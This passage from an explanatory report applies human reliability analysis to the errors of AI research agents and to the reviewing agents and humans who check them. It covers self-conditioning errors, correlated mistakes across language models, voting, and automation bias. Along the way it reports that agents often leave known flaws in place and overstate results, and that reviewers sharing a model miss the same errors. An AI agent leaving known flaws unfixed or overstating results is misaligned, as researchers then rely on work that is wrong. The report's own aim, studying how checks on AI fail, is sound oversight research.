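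The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their doubling time.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, but within that range the success rate stays about the same. An analyst estimating a project's chance of success from its length should check the agent's record on tasks of similar length before trusting a curve.

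### Why a falling rate need not mean that the agent improves

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate even if the agent never improves as it works. A falling rate is therefore not enough to show that the agent has improved, for example by coming to understand the problem.

Suppose an agent starts 100 easy tasks, each with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and 100 hard tasks, each with a 50% chance. In the first hour it fails 10 easy and 50 hard tasks, or 30% of the total. Of the 140 that remain, 90 are easy and 50 are hard, so in the second hour it fails 9 and 25, or 24%. In the third hour the rate is 19%. The overall rate falls because most of the hard tasks have dropped out, even though the chance of failure at each task has stayed the same.

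METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models, a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if each attempt had been independent and METR's curve had given the right success rate.

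Ord mentioned the possibility of a mixture in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves the stronger result that a logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that all have constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates all rise as the agent works. No amount of data on single attempts can distinguish these cases.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes as the agent works. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing one two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours of work without failure. If the rate rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first, so completing the short task twice is more likely. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and β is 0.8. Under Zhao's model, it succeeds on both of two attempts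 33% of the time if the rate falls with k = 0.8, 36% if it is constant, and 43% if it rises with k = 2.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older results, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence suggested a rising rate. The newer results were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

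The test also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. The main one is that a long task resembles a short task continued for longer, which is uncheckable because METR never gave agents the same task at two lengths. If long tasks are harder in other ways, the failure rate could appear to rise even though the agent works equally well throughout. The falling rate that Hamilton and Ord described is therefore a sound description of how success varies between tasks, but weak evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task.

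### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how models perform over the course of a task by making every step the same. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

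The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single slip did not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy still fell over time. The researchers considered two explanations, that the growing text might confuse the model or that the model might be imitating its own earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measuring its accuracy on turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

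They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Largely removed the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors |
| Reasoning before each answer, in models trained to do so | Accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Showing the model only its most recent turns | Accuracy improved as the number of visible turns fell |
| Telling the model to recheck its total | Helped some models early on, but used up their available text sooner |
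| A majority vote among several answers | Slight improvement |

Limiting the visible history worked because the model needed only the current total from earlier steps. A research agent, however, may need a decision it made hundreds of steps earlier.

Training a model on examples of corrected errors also has limits. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model self-correction by training it on reasoning with inserted errors, each followed by a correction. The model learned to fix the inserted errors reliably but not its own.

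The result for reasoning models matters most because current research agents generally use them, but it comes from the Qwen3 family and a simple addition task. Later experiments on how errors build up have often used other kinds of model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents running small models tend to repeat a command that has just failed. Many error messages include a copy of the failed command, and including it made the model about twice as likely to repeat the command. Rewriting the explanation in the message made almost no difference.

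In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. The model, with its reasoning turned off, carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When a program stated the correct count before each record, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, typically after one step.

The evidence on newer reasoning models is less direct. Zhao's results for o3 and GPT-5 are consistent with errors compounding during a task, but also with longer tasks being disproportionately hard. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied usually left known flaws in place. They built on faulty results, though they were not necessarily imitating their errors. Reasoning may keep a model from picking up a habit of making errors but not from relying on a wrong number.

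Reasoning does allow much longer chains of correct steps. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add many numbers in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors are independent, the product rule implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have since overtaken both.

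### What this does to the product rule

Self-conditioning affects the number of errors in a report more than the chance that it contains any. For example, suppose the agent miscopies 0.3% of numbers until it makes an error, and 5% after that. The chance of at least one error in 40 numbers is 11%, the same as with a constant 0.3% rate, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.12 to 0.23, and a report with any error contains two on average instead of about one. A reviewer who finds one wrong number therefore has a stronger reason to check the rest.

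The average error rate has also nearly doubled, to 0.56%. An analyst who put this average into the product rule would get a 20% chance of at least one error instead of 11%. Serval's counting task is an extreme case. With irrelevant text before each record, the model's count was wrong on 63% of lines on one of the two computers, yet it averaged about 146 lines with a correct count per run. Because the model seldom lost count but rarely recovered when it did, the correct input to the product rule is the much lower rate of first errors.

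Length can raise the error rate even before anything has gone wrong. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.3% for the first number to 0.9% for the last (again illustrative), the analyst has to multiply 40 different success rates, and the chance of at least one error rises to 21%. An analyst who used a rate measured on short reports would miss this increase.

To tell these cases apart, the researcher can record where the first error occurs in each earlier report and how many errors follow it. If first errors become more frequent toward the end of the table, that suggests an effect of length. If they are spread evenly through the table and each is followed by a cluster of others, that suggests either self-conditioning or a shared cause such as a wrong file. Giving the agent a fresh context for each number should reduce errors that come from imitating earlier ones, but it won't help if every copy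 of the agent opens the same wrong file.

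## Deciding how much credit to give checks and repeated attempts

An error in a report does harm only if nobody catches it, so the analyst also estimates recovery, the chance that a later check finds the error and somebody corrects it. In the illustrative event tree, the agent had an 18.5% chance of producing a faulty deception report. If the reviewing agent misses one fault in ten, about 1.9% of reports will reach the researcher with an error. This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the agent's errors as easily as anyone else's. If both agents tend to make errors in the same places, the review will catch far fewer of them.

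### How often a checker misses an error

Swain and Guttmann's final handbook of 1983 estimates how often one person fails to notice another's error:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written instructions | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written instructions | 0.2 |
| One-off check with a particular reason to be alert | 0.05 |
| Check that requires the checker to do something, such as take a measurement | 0.01 |
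| Routine check by a second checker | 0.5 |

A routine check misses an error with probability 0.1, but the error factor is 5, so the value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. A checker who has to take a measurement misses a tenth as many errors as one who only looks. A second routine checker misses half of the errors that the first missed, presumably because people relax when they know that a colleague has already looked. Two routine checks therefore miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of errors, rather than the 1% expected if the checks were independent, and the handbook gives no credit for a third.

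Detecting an error is only half of recovery:

chance that an error remains = 1 − (chance of detection × chance of correction)

If a reviewer flags 90% of errors and the agent fixes 80% of the flagged ones (illustrative figures), 28% of the errors remain. The share that gets fixed can be low, since the agents that Fei and colleagues studied usually left known flaws in place.

### What would alert an agent to its own error

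As Norman argued, people notice their own slips more readily than their mistakes, because a mistake matches what they intended to do. An analyst can therefore expect an operator to catch some slips unaided, but should look for an outside signal before giving credit for recovery from a mistake.

An agent that copied a number from the wrong file could discover the error by opening the right one. Rereading the table is unlikely to expose a confabulated number, because it has no source file and looks like the other numbers in the table. Ghanem (2026) explains why in an argument about AI-written software in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*: a model tends to produce the flaws that it considers unlikely to be wrong, so it also tends not to flag them.

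The experiments on self-correction described earlier mostly support this. An agent can notice an error through new evidence, such as a missing results file, a total that doesn't add up, or a program that rejects any number without a source. An instruction to "double-check your work" supplies no such evidence, so the analyst should give it little or no credit. An instruction to reopen the source file for each number deserves more credit if the log shows that the agent did so.

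### The five levels of dependence

When one failure makes another more likely, an analyst using THERP raises the probability of the second by choosing one of five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. In the table, k is the chance that the second person or agent fails if the failures are independent. The third column gives the chance that a reviewer misses a wrong number when k is 0.1. For two failures with a probability of 0.01 each, the last column compares the chance that both occur with the chance under independence.

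| Dependence | Chance of the second failure, given the first | With k = 0.1 | Joint failure of two 0.01 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 6 times as likely |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 15 times as likely |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 50 times as likely |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 times as likely |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one:

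chance of the second failure = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that the first failure causes the second with probability a, and otherwise the second person fails as often as usual. Dependence therefore limits how much a better reviewer can help. Under high dependence, cutting the reviewer's independent miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01 only lowers the actual miss rate from 0.55 to 0.505. Keeping the original reviewer but reducing the dependence from high to low lowers it from 0.55 to 0.145.

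The analyst chooses the level by judging how closely two actions are related, for example in time, place and function. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer guidance breaks this judgment into parts. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, list five relationships that can create dependence. Each has a rough counterpart in the review of the deception report:

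| Relationship between two actions | Counterpart in the review |
|---|---|
| Same functions or systems | Both agents use the same scripts and tools |
| Same location | Both open the same folders |
| Same personnel | Both run on the same model |
| Close in time | The review continues from the first agent's text |
| Same procedures | Both work from the same request or checklist |

The guidance first sorts pairs of actions into independent, completely dependent, and everything in between. For a pair in between, a quick version of the method gives each relevant link its own probability, d, of causing the second failure:

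chance of the second failure = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

For example, if k is 0.1 and the two links are 0.1 and 0.3, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 43%. The result depends on judgment as much as THERP's does, but a reader can see which link contributes most and try to remove it.

### An attempt to measure dependence

According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for THERP's levels of dependence. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The levels are also unevenly spaced, with nothing between 14% and 50%. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also object that THERP does not consistently cover the range of possible dependence.

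Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from students' errors in starting up a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators hardly ever made errors on the simplified simulator. Rearranging the combined equation gives:

a = (c − k) ÷ (1 − k)

Here c is the share of runs in which the second action failed, counting only runs in which the first failed. Estimates of c for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. All were above THERP's moderate level, and five were at or above its high level, allowing for rounding.

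These estimates are too uncertain to replace THERP's values. Each is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single run in which both actions failed. The table also contains no pairs that look independent, because every pair in it had at least one joint failure.

Another problem is the value of k, the rate at which an action fails independently of earlier failures. Yang and Park took 0.001 from SPAR-H, reasoning that earlier failures already affected the students' own rates. But the students failed many actions far more often than that. In one pair, students who failed the first action failed the second 53% of the time, and the estimated dependence was also 53%. Students failed that second action in about a third of all runs, and using a third as k would lower the estimate to 30%. The true independent rate is probably between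 0.001 and a third.

A regression suggested that dependence was lower when the two actions took place on different screens but higher when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a fault and acting on it are parts of one task. Yang and Park describe the work as preliminary and are adding more data. The exact percentages mean little for now, but the results are a reason not to assume low dependence by default.

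### Errors that language models share

Two reviewers can fail together without any contact between them, simply because some problems are hard for both. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from the study of software reliability:

chance that an error escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the tasks where the author tends to make them. Suppose that on half of all tasks the author errs 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 2% of errors, while on the other half both rates are 18% (illustrative figures). Both rates average 10%, so if they were independent, errors would escape on 1% of tasks. The actual figure is 1.64%. Language models trained on similar text may share blind spots as well as find the same problems hard.

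*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Overlap was higher among models from the same company, and also among highly accurate models from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

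A reviewer will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A researcher who picks a strong model to review a weaker agent should therefore expect it to overrate the agent.

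A different brand is only a rough guide to a different way of failing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find a better one by comparing how 38 models write. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with ordinary compression software, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of one model's response, C(y) that of another's, and C(xy) that of the two joined together, then:

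distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two responses that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,300 bytes together have a distance of 0.3. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 0.9 because they share fewer patterns. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance due to character frequency and tested whether the rest predicted shared wrong answers on ten sets of questions.

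Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The link between writing and shared errors is modest, with a correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, and even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than chance. Comparing how models write could still help a researcher choose between two candidate reviewers.

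In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vote can overcome shared errors. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

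Manrique and colleagues' results are more favorable to majority voting than their conclusion that it does not help. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat all but the best four. Voting is a reasonable choice only for someone who doesn't know which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include a correct one 98.7% of the time, so this result does not support their argument that the models collectively know the answers.

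Some of the errors that models shared came from flawed questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one had a misprint in an answer option. A research agent and its reviewer face the same problem if the request mentions a file that neither has.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every version on a million random test cases (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

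The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults were generally more obscure than the unique ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unique faults more easily, leaving faults that come from common misconceptions. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these shared failures.

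Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents with different models, agent software and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same cases even though they were written in different languages.

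Voting still reduced failures by a factor of three. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence in favor of the method. The result also shows how much dependence between the programs limited the benefit. Given their individual failure rates, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 cases if the programs had failed independently, a reduction by a factor of more than a thousand.

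Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems with 12 models. They calculated how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

share of benefit = (reliability with voting − average reliability) ÷ (reliability if independent − average reliability)

Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the benefit that independent programs would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. With five programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independence would have raised it to about 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style, so giving a reviewing agent new instructions probably won't make it independent.

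### When voting works

Some engineers are much more optimistic about voting. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose dividing work into tiny actions, having several models do each one, and taking the most common answer. Suppose each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least three of five answers are wrong is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

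With up to 13 answers, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, a famous target in manufacturing known as Six Sigma.

The calculation is correct if errors are independent, but Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between errors by different models. They also give a limit for correlated errors:

error with voting ≤ (1 − correlation) × error if independent + correlation × error of one model

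With a correlation of 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. This is an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower, but the formula no longer guarantees anything close to 3.4 per million. Rearranging Patel and colleagues' formula gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005 with 13 answers, but they say their system could tolerate up to 0.99.

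Their results also weakly suggest that errors clustered on certain actions. The models disagreed enough to trigger extra answers on about 11% of actions. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of error, two or more of the first five would be wrong only 2.3% of the time. Some actions were probably much harder than others, although the software may also have counted differently worded correct answers as disagreements.

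Adding more models doesn't remove a shared error. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for a statistical model of true-or-false questions, in which each answer depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share. Even with infinitely many models, the error rate cannot fall below:

minimum error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(error of one model) ÷ √ρ)

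Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability, Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, and ρ is the strength of the shared difficulty. For a 5% error rate and ρ = 0.5, the minimum is 1%.

Voting has nevertheless produced at least one spectacular success. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have spoiled it. Each model call chose a single move, and the system kept asking until one move led the others by a set number of votes. If each vote has an independent error rate e, and all wrong votes favor the same move, then with a required lead of k votes:

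chance of choosing the wrong move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − e) ÷ e)^k)

As an illustration, if each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at any one step is about one in 96 million, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 1%.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well, for reasons that an analyst can look for in other tasks:

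- Each step has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can count the votes.
- The models are right more often than wrong on every single step, and not just on average. If they are wrong 60% of the time on some question and always in the same way, a vote among five is wrong 68% of the time.
- Each call receives all the information it needs, and that information is correct.
- Somebody has already settled the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues gave it to the models, which only had to carry it out.

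Copying a number from a clearly labeled file meets these conditions, so copying the 40 numbers in the deception report several times should remove most random slips. A vote on what the researcher meant by "deception" meets almost none of the conditions. If the request is misleading, ten copies of the agent may agree on the wrong interpretation, and their agreement will make that interpretation look more certain than it is.

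### Reviewers who stop checking

Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer independent of the machine. The same probably applies to an agent that reads another agent's conclusions first, so an analyst should not treat a chain of such agents as independent checks.

The researcher who reads the report last is also a checker, and people check less when they trust a machine. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence of this tendency, called automation bias, from medicine, aviation and the military. In one randomized study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Across several studies, clinicians changed a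 correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice.

Most of these people had to decide quickly, and a researcher with a report usually has more time. Stein expects a slower problem in document reviews, where reviewers learn over months that the system is nearly always right, so they stop looking at the evidence and gradually lose the skill to evaluate it. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this, because each may assume that somebody else has checked. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated system had failed to flag. Experts were less susceptible than novices but not immune.

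Stein recommends independent verification and periodic reviews without AI. For pilots, training that includes deliberate automation failures works better than warnings that the automation might fail. For the deception report, the researcher could check a few numbers and write down a tentative conclusion before opening the second agent's review.

### Choosing a level for the reviewer

No study has measured THERP's degree of dependence for an AI agent and its reviewer, so any rule for choosing a level is a judgment. A cautious one is to choose a level separately for each type of error, according to what the reviewer checks and what caused the error:

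1. Use complete dependence if the reviewer has no evidence that could expose the error. A reviewer that sees only the finished report can't tell that a number came from the wrong folder.
2. Use high dependence if the cause of the error is likely to affect the reviewer too. This applies to misleading file names, and to habits of judgment when both agents run on the same model.
3. Use moderate dependence if the reviewer runs on a different model, works from the original request and files, and reaches its own conclusion before reading the agent's.
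4. Use low dependence for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, if the reviewer reopens the source of every number.
5. Use zero dependence only if a test has shown that the reviewer catches the agent's own errors as often as other people's.

If more than one rule applies, the analyst should use the lowest level only when the log shows that the reviewer did the extra work.

Suppose the reviewer of the deception report runs on the same model as the agent. It has the same request and access to the files, and it reopens the source of each number. Its independent miss rate is 0.1, as in a routine human check, and someone corrects every error it finds. The error probabilities come from the earlier event tree, and all figures are illustrative.

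| Error | Chance before review | Level and reason | Chance that the reviewer misses it | Chance that it remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | 5.0% | Complete, because only the ambiguous request could expose it | 1 | 5.0% |
| Wrong folder | 3.1% | High, because the folder's name misleads both agents | 0.55 | 1.7% |
| Miscopied number | 10.4% | Low, because the slip is random and the reviewer reopens the file | 0.145 | 1.5% |

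The chance that one of these errors reaches the researcher is about 8.2%, more than four times the 1.9% we would expect under independence. Miscopied numbers were the most likely error before the review, but misread requests account for most of the remaining risk. A better reviewing model would hardly change that. The researcher, who knows what the request meant, could instead read the agent's plan before the experiments begin. If that catches nine in ten misreadings, the total falls to 3.7%.

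The tree doesn't cover sweeping conclusions. A reviewer that runs on the same model probably also tends to overstate results, so high dependence is a sensible starting assumption for these conclusions too.

A researcher who reviews many reports can replace these judgments with a measurement. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the author's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source:

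coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the author's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors

Suppose a careful audit finds 50 errors that the agent made, 20 of which the reviewer had missed. A colleague plants 50 errors of similar kinds and difficulty in other reports, and the reviewer misses 5. The miss rates are 40% and 10%, so their ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the agent and reviewer share blind spots. Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 0.33, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

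With only 50 of the agent's errors, the degree of dependence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.50, even if the 10% is exact. The estimate is also probably too low, because the audit will have missed some of the errors that are hardest to see, and the reviewer probably missed them too. Until the researcher has more data, it is safer to assume high dependence.
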